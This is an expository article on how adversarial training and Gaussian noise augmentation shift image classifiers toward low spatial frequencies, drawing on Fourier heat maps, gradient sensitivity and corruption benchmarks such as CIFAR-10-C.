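# Which features adversarial training makes robust: the spatial-frequency account

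## Adversarial training, robust features and spatial frequency

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a label such as "truck" or "frog". A network trained in the ordinary way can label new photographs very accurately and still mislabel one that someone has altered by an amount too small to see. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered in this way. It makes the network harder to fool and also changes which patterns in a picture the network uses.

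Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, described that change in terms of spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image. They argued that adversarial training and adding random noise to training images, which takes less computation, both make a network rely more on coarse, slowly varying patterns and less on fine ones. That would explain why networks trained in these ways perform better on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but often worse on images with fog and low contrast.

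### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one but that the network misclassifies. Anyone who can compute the network's gradients can usually find one with little computation. An attacker uses gradients to adjust the pixels so that the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are, goes up, whereas training uses them to adjust the network's parameters and lower the loss.

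Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues first fix a set S of allowed perturbations, then minimise the average of the worst loss that any member of S can cause:

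min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. S is usually an ℓ∞ ball, which lets each pixel value change by at most a budget ε, independently of the others. For pixel values from 0 to 1, common budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes). Both are still in use, for example in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

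Researchers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten steps of 2/255 for training and twenty of 1/255 for testing. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

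PGD could miss a much worse perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The result is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't prove that no worse perturbation exists.

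Adversarial training protects a network against attacks but lowers its accuracy on clean images. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary version scored 85.6% on clean images and 0.3% under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 40.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 70.7%.

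Gaussian augmentation does not require an attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw a standard deviation σ at random between zero and an upper bound, then add independent Gaussian noise with that σ to every pixel. Yin and colleagues generate new noise this way for each training batch, with an upper bound of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and clip the resulting pixel values to the range 0 to 1.

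Ford and colleagues explain why random noise and worst-case perturbations have similar effects on training with a geometric argument about linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is flat. If such a classifier errs on a fraction μ of copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√3072, or about 5.54, from the original. A 1% error rate on noisy copies therefore implies an error more than twenty times closer to the original than a typical copy, in a direction that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Real networks have curved boundaries, but most test images in Ford and colleagues' measurements fell near the linear prediction. Gaussian augmentation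 and adversarial training both increased the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, with Gaussian augmentation doing more for noise tolerance and adversarial training more for distance.

### What counts as a robust feature

The word "feature" has a precise meaning in this literature, which it owes to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a real number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

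E[ y f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

E[ inf over δ in Δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here "inf" is the lowest value that any allowed perturbation can produce. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, meaning that it helps on clean images but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature, because any correlation with the label lowers the loss. The min-max objective penalizes reliance on non-robust features, because it leads to a high worst-case loss.

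Under this definition, whether a feature is robust can depend on the set of perturbations Δ, so a claim that a feature is robust is incomplete unless it specifies Δ. For example, suppose one feature measures the overall brightness of an image and another measures faint differences between neighbouring pixels. Under a small ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can reverse the faint differences but can shift the average brightness by no more than ε. If Δ instead contains only large, uniform changes in brightness, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same unless pixels saturate, but the brightness feature becomes useless.

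Ilyas and colleagues also showed that non-robust features carry real information about the classes. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it reached good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also hold for real images. The result does not rule out other sources of vulnerability, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps their definition but distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in a particular network without adding or removing any feature of the data.

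The spatial-frequency account is an empirical claim about which features satisfy the definition when Δ is a small ℓ∞ ball. The claim goes beyond the definition, which doesn't mention frequency, and stating it requires a way to decompose images by frequency.

### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. For an image of M by N pixels, the coefficient for the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other is

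F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

summed over all pixels (m, n). Each coefficient is a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its position. Charts of these coefficients normally place the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest towards the corners.

Three simple images, each 32 pixels square, show how to read such a chart. A uniformly grey image has a single non-zero coefficient, at the centre. If the brightness rises and falls once from left to right, a pair of coefficients appears right beside the centre, one on each side. A checkerboard that alternates light and dark at every pixel has all its energy, apart from its average grey, in the corner, at 16 cycles in each direction, which is the fastest variation the grid can hold. Photographs mix these frequencies. Sky and broad shading contribute mostly near the centre, while fur,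 grass and sharp edges also contribute far from it.

The transform is reversible, so one can delete some coefficients and transform back to get a filtered image. A low-pass filter keeps the coefficients near the centre and blurs the picture, while a high-pass filter keeps the outer ones and leaves faint outlines and texture. Yin and colleagues use a square region of the frequency chart and Chen and colleagues use a circle, so the same stated bandwidth does not mean quite the same filter. The transform is also linear, so a perturbation has its own spectrum, separate from that of the image underneath. Researchers can subtract the clean image from the altered one, transform the difference, and average the result over many images.

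Some studies instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a closely related transform used in JPEG compression. It builds images from cosines alone, so its coefficients are real numbers, and it treats an image as mirrored at its borders, whereas the Fourier transform treats it as repeating. The two serve much the same purpose for sorting image content from coarse to fine.

The power of natural images at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^α, with α near 2. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) shows nearly the same curve for scenes that look very different, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured a slope close to −2 over 12,000 patches from a standard photograph collection. The exponent varies a little with content. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of a picture with tree trunks but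 few leaves, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies. With an exponent of exactly 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power of a wave to a quarter. In an image 32 pixels wide, the waves between 8 and 16 cycles then make up about three-quarters of all the waves below 16 cycles but hold only about a quarter of the energy, or less if the image's average brightness is counted.

"High-frequency" and "low-frequency" are relative terms. Yin and colleagues call a change high-frequency when a larger share of its energy lies at high frequencies than is normal for photographs, even if that energy is spread evenly across all frequencies. The terms also simplify a continuous scale. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) cautions against a simple two-way split after finding that robustness did not vary steadily along that scale.

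### The common corruptions

Ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur are more common in images than adversarial perturbations. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two test sets for them, ImageNet-C, which is built from the ImageNet validation images, and a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. Each applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) at five levels of severity. The corruptions are not tailored to the network, so the benchmarks measure average performance, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen.

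The benchmark code, which the software library YAMLE adapts, makes it fairly easy to infer the spatial frequencies at which each change to an image has its energy. The spectra that Yin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C agree with these inferences.

| Corruption | What the code does | Where the energy of the change lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds an independent random number to every pixel | Evenly across all frequencies, so high relative to photographs |
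| Defocus blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Towards high frequencies, where it removes detail |
| Contrast | Pulls every pixel towards the image's mean colour | Low frequencies |
| Fog | Adds a smooth random cloud, then rescales the brightness | Low frequencies |

Contrast is the simplest case. At the highest severity for small images, the code keeps 15% of each pixel's distance from the mean. It removes a scaled copy of the image, so the removed part has the spectrum of a photograph. Fog also reduces contrast. On large images at the highest severity, the rescaling leaves a fully bright picture with only a quarter of its original contrast, under a cloud that is mostly coarse. "Low-frequency corruption" accurately describes the total energy in both cases, but reducing contrast also weakens fine detail, in exactly the same proportion as everything else.

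Two differences in method affect comparisons between papers. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption also includes slight compression damage. Yin and colleagues avoided this by applying the corruptions in memory. The usual summary score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors by those of a reference network. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the reference, while Yin and colleagues used their own ordinarily trained model, so their scores are not on the same scale.

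### Fine detail that predicts the label

High frequencies contain information that helps classify images, so a network can lose accuracy if adversarial training makes it ignore them. Yin and colleagues tested for this information by training and testing ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. With high-pass filtering, accuracy reached about 50% on images so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values before a person could see anything in them. With low-pass filtering so strong that the images looked like simple blobs of colour, a network still exceeded 30%. Guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%.

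Fine detail therefore carries a great deal of information about the label. But training a network only on filtered images cannot settle whether an ordinary network uses that detail when given the whole image. Wang and colleagues offer some direct evidence that it does. They show eight CIFAR-10 test images that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone and wrongly from the low frequencies alone, although the low-frequency versions looked almost unchanged to people. However, they selected those eight to make the point, and another of their experiments gives evidence against it. Networks that they trained only on high-frequency versions scored at most 20% on the original test images, against 62% to 77% for networks trained on low-frequency versions.

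Wang and colleagues' 20% and Yin and colleagues' 50% come from different tests as well as different datasets. Yin and colleagues filtered the test images in the same way as the training images, so their figure measures how much label information the fine detail contains. Wang and colleagues tested on unfiltered images, whose strong low-frequency content was absent from the training images and could have overridden what the network had learned. Measuring how much an ordinary network depends on each frequency requires training it on complete images and then disturbing the frequencies separately. Yin and colleagues did this with the Fourier heat map, a chart of the error rate when a single wave of fixed size is added to every test image.

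## How training changes a model's sensitivity at each frequency

### The Fourier heat map

To fill one cell of a Fourier heat map, Yin and colleagues start from an image U_ij that contains a single wave. Its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at position (i, j) and at the mirror position across the centre, where any image made of real numbers must have a matching coefficient. They scale U_ij so that its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, equals one. Then they add it to a test image X:

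X̃_ij = X + r v U_ij

The size of the wave is set by v. The sign r is +1 or −1 at random, and −1 swaps the wave's light and dark bands. A colour image has a wave added to each channel separately. The value of cell (i, j) is the network's error rate on the altered images. Repeating this for every position produces a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre. One half of the map repeats the other because the coefficients are mirrored.

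The CIFAR-10 experiment used v = 4, 1,000 randomly chosen test images and three versions of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network. The ordinarily trained version made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both made the network far more robust at the higher frequencies. They also shrank the area of low error in the middle of the map, so both versions did somewhat worse than the ordinary one at the lowest frequencies.

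The ImageNet maps, for a ResNet-50 with v = 15.7 and the whole validation set, show a similar change under Gaussian augmentation. They include no adversarially trained network. The third network compared used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, and had the largest region of low error around the centre. The maps cover only 63 by 63 cells, less than a tenth of the full chart. Their outermost waves have 31 cycles across the image, whereas an image 224 pixels wide can hold 112. "High frequency" therefore refers to coarser patterns, relative to the pixel grid, on the ImageNet maps than on the CIFAR-10 maps.

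Yin and colleagues then replaced single waves with filtered noise. They drew Gaussian noise for each channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, passed it through a low-pass or high-pass filter, and rescaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of 8. A low-pass bandwidth of 3 leaves only a uniform shift and waves of at most one cycle in each direction. With this noise, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the two networks with modified training. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did much better than the ordinary one.

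For adversarial training, the low-frequency half of that result is weaker than it looks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Yin and colleagues report error rates of 3.7% for the ordinary network, 6.3% with Gaussian augmentation and 12.8% with adversarial training. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one even without added noise. It made more than half as many as the network trained with Gaussian augmentation, so in that comparison the noise did widen the gap. The heat maps call for the same caution, because they show total error rather than the increase over clean error.

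The CIFAR-10 heat map tests networks on much larger single-frequency changes than those used in training. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker who changes every pixel of a 32-by-32 channel by the full amount produces an ℓ2 norm of 32 × 8/255, or about 1.0. The waves on the map are four times that size, and the filtered noise is eight times. A wave of norm 4 changes a pixel by up to about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 45/255. Gaussian augmentation is closer in total size, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 3.2 per channel, but the noise is spread over all frequencies, so each wave has a norm of only about 0.14. The gains at high frequencies show that the protection extends well past the training budget, but the losses at low frequencies might not appear for changes within it.

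Researchers still use the method, often on networks unrelated to adversarial training. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applies it to networks pretrained without labels, starting with coarse image content, and reports much lower error near the centre but higher error at mid-to-high frequencies. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses it to compare CIFAR-10 networks with most of their weights removed.

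### Why single waves disturb convolutional networks

Yin and colleagues tried waves because the Fourier transform offers a convenient set of directions. Tsuzuku and Sato, working concurrently, gave a reason to expect waves to be especially harmful to convolutional networks (*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2018).

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. If the image wraps around at its borders, a layer that receives a pure wave returns a wave of the same frequency, changed only in strength and position. A stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear between them therefore acts on each frequency separately. Some single wave, with a particular mix of the colour channels, is then amplified at least as much as any other input of the same norm. Tsuzuku and Sato prove this and show that it still holds with skip connections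 and normalization layers. Layers that shrink the image weaken the result slightly, because they mix a few frequencies.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof only suggests where to look. Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to images and recorded the fool ratio, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel changing by more than 10/255, the most damaging wave changed 82% of a Wide ResNet's predictions, against 8% for random noise within the same limit. On ImageNet, a single wave applied to every image and all four networks changed between 35% and 50% of predictions at 10/255, against 8% to 12% for random noise. Changing a single pixel, even by the full brightness range, had almost no effect on any dataset. Tsuzuku and Sato's charts put high frequencies in the centre, the opposite of Yin and colleagues' convention.

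The ℓ2 norm of these waves is less than a quarter of that used for Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 map, and close to the usual adversarial budget. An ordinary network is therefore vulnerable to single waves even when the perturbation is not very large.

A multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, had no comparable weak spots on most datasets, which is consistent with convolution causing them. The weak spots were not always at high frequencies. On ImageNet, they were at low and middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively robust to the finest patterns. This fits the ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues, which only go up to 31 cycles and show at least 95% error over a large area around the centre for a larger perturbation of norm 40.

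The linear argument implies that the worst direction is a wave, but not which wave. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* for linear convolutional networks trained with a penalty on large weights. They proved that the penalty acts on each frequency separately and increasingly favours using few frequencies as the network gets deeper. As a result, training keeps large weights for the frequencies with the most power in the training images and suppresses the others. In experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, sensitivity also followed the spectrum of the training images, more closely in deeper networks and under stronger weight penalties.

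### The spectra of adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack can also show the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable, because the attacker can place a perturbation of limited size at any of them. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, kept the cases in which the network misclassified the altered image, and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation. Perturbations against the ordinary network covered the whole frequency range, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum much like that of a photograph.

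The paper describes the perturbations that fool the ordinary network in two ways. The figure caption calls them "uniformly distributed across frequency components", while the main text says they are more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are. These can both be true, because a flat spectrum has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Yin and colleagues' heat map shows an ordinary network failing at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies should easily find errors at lower ones. They give this as the reason that JPEG compression and similar filters do not protect against worst-case attacks. A reader who takes the main text to mean that attackers use mainly high frequencies will expect too much from defences that remove them.

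They also warn that the spectrum depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. The sign step in PGD, for instance, discards information about where the gradient is large. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* partly addresses this concern by showing that the spectra for its ImageNet networks stayed highly consistent across three ℓ∞ budgets, an attack with an ℓ2 budget, and the fast gradient sign method.

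The recent paper *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* finds the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks in PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. It also examines a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Like an adversarially trained network, this classifier had low sensitivity at high frequencies. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness. The spectrum of a successful attack shows how the attacker divides the perturbation among frequencies but not how large the perturbation must be, so two networks with similar spectra can differ greatly in robustness.

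### Measuring sensitivity from the gradient

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) obtain the sensitivity at every frequency from a single gradient calculation per image. They use ordinary software to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then apply a change of basis to get the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients.

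Let z be the Fourier coefficients of the image x, so that x = F⁻¹z, where F is the Fourier transform. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is the adjoint of F⁻¹ (its conjugate transpose) applied to the gradient with respect to x. If one scales the transform so that it preserves lengths, which makes it unitary, the adjoint of F⁻¹ is F itself. Therefore

∇_z L = F(∇_x L)

In words, the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is the gradient in Fourier space. The same argument works for a suitably scaled discrete cosine transform. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the pixel gradient over the colour channels, transform it, and square the size of each coefficient to get its power. They then add up the power in each ring at distance k from the centre and divide by the total, leaving out the central coefficient:

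P_k = (power in ring k) / (power in all rings)

The network's Fourier sensitivity is the list of values P_k, averaged over 1,000 validation images. The list leaves out the centre, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to uniform changes in brightness.

Ordinary training made ResNet-50s most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to middle frequencies on ImageNet. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, even ordinary training made networks most sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets made networks most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets and, on ImageNet, across several architectures. These results supply the comparison missing from Yin and colleagues' ImageNet maps.

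Gaussian augmentation, by contrast, shifted the gradient only slightly towards low frequencies, although it looked about as effective as adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 heat map. A more likely explanation than weaker noise is that P_k measures only the relative size of the gradient at different frequencies. If Gaussian augmentation shrinks the gradient at every frequency, the error rate under a large wave can fall a great deal while P_k hardly changes. Weaker noise can't explain the difference on CIFAR-10, because Krishnamachari and colleagues used a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, the top of Yin and colleagues' range.

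P_k adds up sensitivity over a whole ring, and rings at higher frequencies contain more waves, so P_k would rise with frequency for most of the range even if a network were equally sensitive to every wave. A finding that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is most sensitive to high frequencies on this measure may therefore describe much the same behaviour as the flat PGD spectrum of Yin and colleagues. Godfrey and colleagues instead average the gradient within each ring, and find that sensitivity follows the spectrum of photographs, which is concentrated at low frequencies. The averaging may explain part of the difference between their result and that of Krishnamachari and colleagues. It can't explain all of it, because the lowest frequencies did an ordinary network the least harm on a heat map, which involves no rings.

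The gradient measure and the PGD spectrum are not independent evidence, because PGD moves along the gradient. Its perturbations should therefore have roughly the gradient's spectrum, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the two matched closely. Their heat maps are a better check because they are made by adding fixed waves to the images, which requires no gradient. Ordinary networks made most errors at middle to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on SVHN, in agreement with the gradients.

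### Sensitivity and reliance

All of these methods measure sensitivity, meaning how much a network's output or accuracy changes when someone disturbs a frequency band. But Yin and colleagues draw a conclusion about reliance, meaning how much the network uses the information in that band to classify. Sensitivity and reliance can differ even in a very simple classifier.

Suppose a classifier computes a + 4b, where a measures a coarse pattern and b a fine one, and a positive total means "frog". In a typical frog picture a is 10 and b is 0.5, so the total is 12. The classifier relies mostly on the coarse pattern, because deleting it lowers the total by 10, while deleting the fine pattern lowers it by only 2. But the classifier is four times as sensitive to changes in the fine pattern, so an attacker can bring the total to zero by lowering b by 3, compared with 12 for a.

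For a linear classifier, deleting a frequency band changes the score by the band's content multiplied by the classifier's weights on it. For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the relation holds only approximately and for small changes. Sensitivity is therefore good evidence of how much a network relies on a band when the content stays the same, as when comparing two networks in the same band on the same images. It is poor evidence for comparing bands within one network, because photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies. Even when the content stays the same, a network can be sensitive to two bands and lose little accuracy when either is deleted, if both carry the same information about the label.

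Some papers use "sensitivity" and "reliance" interchangeably. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* calls the spectrum of its PGD perturbations a "reliance profile", although a perturbation spectrum measures sensitivity, meaning the frequencies where small changes do the most damage. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define reliance as the accuracy a network loses when a feature is suppressed, and separate it from the network's preference when two features conflict. When they smoothed away texture with a filter that removes about half of an image's high-frequency energy, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy.

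Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured reliance and sensitivity with one experiment. They divided the spectrum into bands with equal shares of the total coefficient size, deleted one band at a time from the test images, and recorded how much accuracy ordinarily trained networks lost. That loss measures reliance. Dividing it by the mean squared change in the pixels gives the damage per unit of distortion, which is much closer to sensitivity. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the networks lost the most accuracy when the lower bands were deleted, but the damage per unit of distortion was greatest in the middle and higher bands. On CIFAR-10, both measures were highest in the middle and higher bands. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) also reports that convolutional networks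 use high-frequency components much less than low and middle ones, which is compatible with the networks being very sensitive to changes in the high frequencies.

Testing directly whether adversarial training changes a network's reliance on particular frequencies requires removing frequencies from images and comparing networks that were trained differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues deleted every wave outside a circle in frequency space, with the radius measured in cycles per image. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on 25 ImageNet classes.

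| Training | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | ImageNet subset, unfiltered | Radius 37 | Radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 84.8% | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 54.3% |

The CIFAR-10 results strongly support the claim about adversarial training. At radius 7, the ordinary network lost 70 percentage points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one lost fewer than 6. The network trained with Gaussian noise lost 62, so it still depended heavily on finer detail, even though such a network was far less sensitive to high-frequency noise in Yin and colleagues' heat map. The Gaussian-trained network seems to have learned to tolerate noise in the higher frequencies while still using them.

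On the ImageNet subset, adversarial training barely changed the accuracy lost to low-pass filtering, which was 27 points at radius 20 against 30 for the ordinary network, and Gaussian augmentation increased it. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a network that Krishnamachari and colleagues trained with a penalty on its gradient at middle and high frequencies reached 67.8% on the same filtered images. The adversarially trained network may have used waves of more than 20 cycles, which are still fairly coarse in an image 224 pixels wide. It may also have performed badly because strongly blurred pictures were unlike anything in its training. Deleting a frequency band always creates unfamiliar images, so this kind of test can overstate how much a network relies on that band.

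In some newer models the two quantities do coincide. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well models that take both images and text detect patterns at each frequency, then adds noise of equal size in different bands. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies the models detected best. Removing frequencies instead of adding noise gave similar results. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also studies such models but finds no favoured band. Low-frequency and high-frequency noise caused comparable instability, and removing either end of the spectrum caused failures.

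## What happens to accuracy under fog, contrast and noise

Yin and colleagues proposed the frequency account to explain results that Ford and colleagues had published shortly before. Ford and colleagues had tested three versions of one CIFAR-10 network on the common corruptions. Mądry and colleagues had released the ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and Ford and colleagues trained the third with Gaussian augmentation, with σ up to 0.1. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both raised accuracy on every type of noise and lowered it on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast level, the ordinary network scored 85.66%, the adversarially trained one 55.29% and the one with Gaussian augmentation 19.36%, where guessing gives 10%. In the most severe fog, they scored 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0% respectively.

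At the mildest level of fog or contrast, the adversarially trained network was about 8 points behind the ordinary one, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the most severe level the gap exceeded 30 points, so lower clean accuracy alone can't explain it. More training noise also made the accuracy losses worse. When the upper limit on σ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, average accuracy over the five levels fell from 71.5% to 51.8% on fog and from 58.9% to 41.5% on contrast.

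Yin and colleagues ran the same comparison with their own ordinary and Gaussian-trained networks. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels, with the change from its clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 (−6.3) | 71.9 (−21.8) | 72.6 (−14.6) |
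| Contrast | 82.3 (−14.0) | 57.0 (−36.7) | 77.0 (−10.3) |
| Brightness | 94.9 (−1.3) | 92.4 (−1.3) | 87.1 (−0.2) |
| Shot noise | 67.7 (−28.5) | 92.3 (−1.4) | 82.8 (−4.5) |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 (−11.7) | 83.7 (−10.0) | 83.6 (−3.7) |

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the summary score. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error also rose, from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides the network's errors on each corruption by the ordinary network's, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. On fog, the adversarially trained network made 2.7 times as many errors as the ordinary one, which outweighs halving the errors on shot noise.

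### The share of energy at high frequencies

To test whether frequency explains which corruptions get better and which get worse, Yin and colleagues gave each corruption a number. If X is a clean image and C(X) the corrupted one, the fraction of high-frequency energy is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a high-pass filter. They averaged this fraction over all validation images and all five levels. They then plotted one point per corruption, with the fraction on the horizontal axis and the change in accuracy from the ordinary network on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line for each way of training. For both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training the line slopes upwards, from losses on corruptions with little high-frequency energy to gains on those with a lot.

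"High frequency" is a broad category here. The filter has a bandwidth of 27 on a chart 32 cells wide, so it keeps every wave with at least three cycles in both directions, or 729 of the 1,024 waves. Pure Gaussian noise therefore has a high-frequency fraction of about 71%. The filter removes any wave with two cycles or fewer in either direction, including very fine stripes that run parallel to an edge of the image. The fraction can separate fog from noise, but it gives little information about which frequencies in between matter.

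The frequency account also ignores how large a change is, and brightness shows that low-frequency energy alone isn't enough to lower accuracy. Brightening an image is mostly a uniform shift, which is the lowest frequency of all. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measured the average size of each corruption on CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity, brightness has an ℓ2 norm of 13.0, compared with 10.2 for fog and 9.5 for contrast, yet it hardly affects any of the three networks in the table. Fog and contrast, unlike brightness, also weaken the patterns that a classifier needs. Yin and colleagues themselves call the account less predictive at low frequencies, because training on random noise with the same spectrum as fog made a network worse on fog.

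A better test of the account uses neither noise nor attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network behind a fixed low-pass filter, which let through only waves of up to seven cycles in each direction. The network scored 92.4% on clean images, 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. Its losses of 10.4 points on fog and 23.2 on contrast were both well above the ordinary network's, but it scored 89.3% on Gaussian blur, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary network. Restricting a network to coarse patterns is therefore enough to produce losses on fog and contrast and a gain on blur.

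A high-pass filter should have the opposite effect, and on ImageNet it did. Yin and colleagues used one that removed only the waves with zero horizontal or vertical cycles, including the image's average brightness. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 75.0% on clean images, but rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though by much more on noise than on fog.

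### Correcting for lower clean accuracy

The fitted lines, like the heat maps, don't correct for clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained network's 9-point deficit on clean images lowers its whole line. The deficit doesn't change the slope, so adversarial training still improves robustness to high-frequency corruptions relative to low-frequency ones. But whether it makes a network less robust to a particular low-frequency corruption depends on how one accounts for the deficit.

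The bracketed figures in the table measure each network against its own clean accuracy. By this measure, the adversarially trained network still lost more accuracy than the ordinary one under fog, 14.6 points against 6.3. It lost less under contrast, 10.3 against 14.0, and almost nothing under brightness. Fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested on which the adversarially trained network lost more than the ordinary one. This comparison also strengthens the claim about blur, because the adversarially trained network lost only a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one on defocus blur, even though it scored slightly lower.

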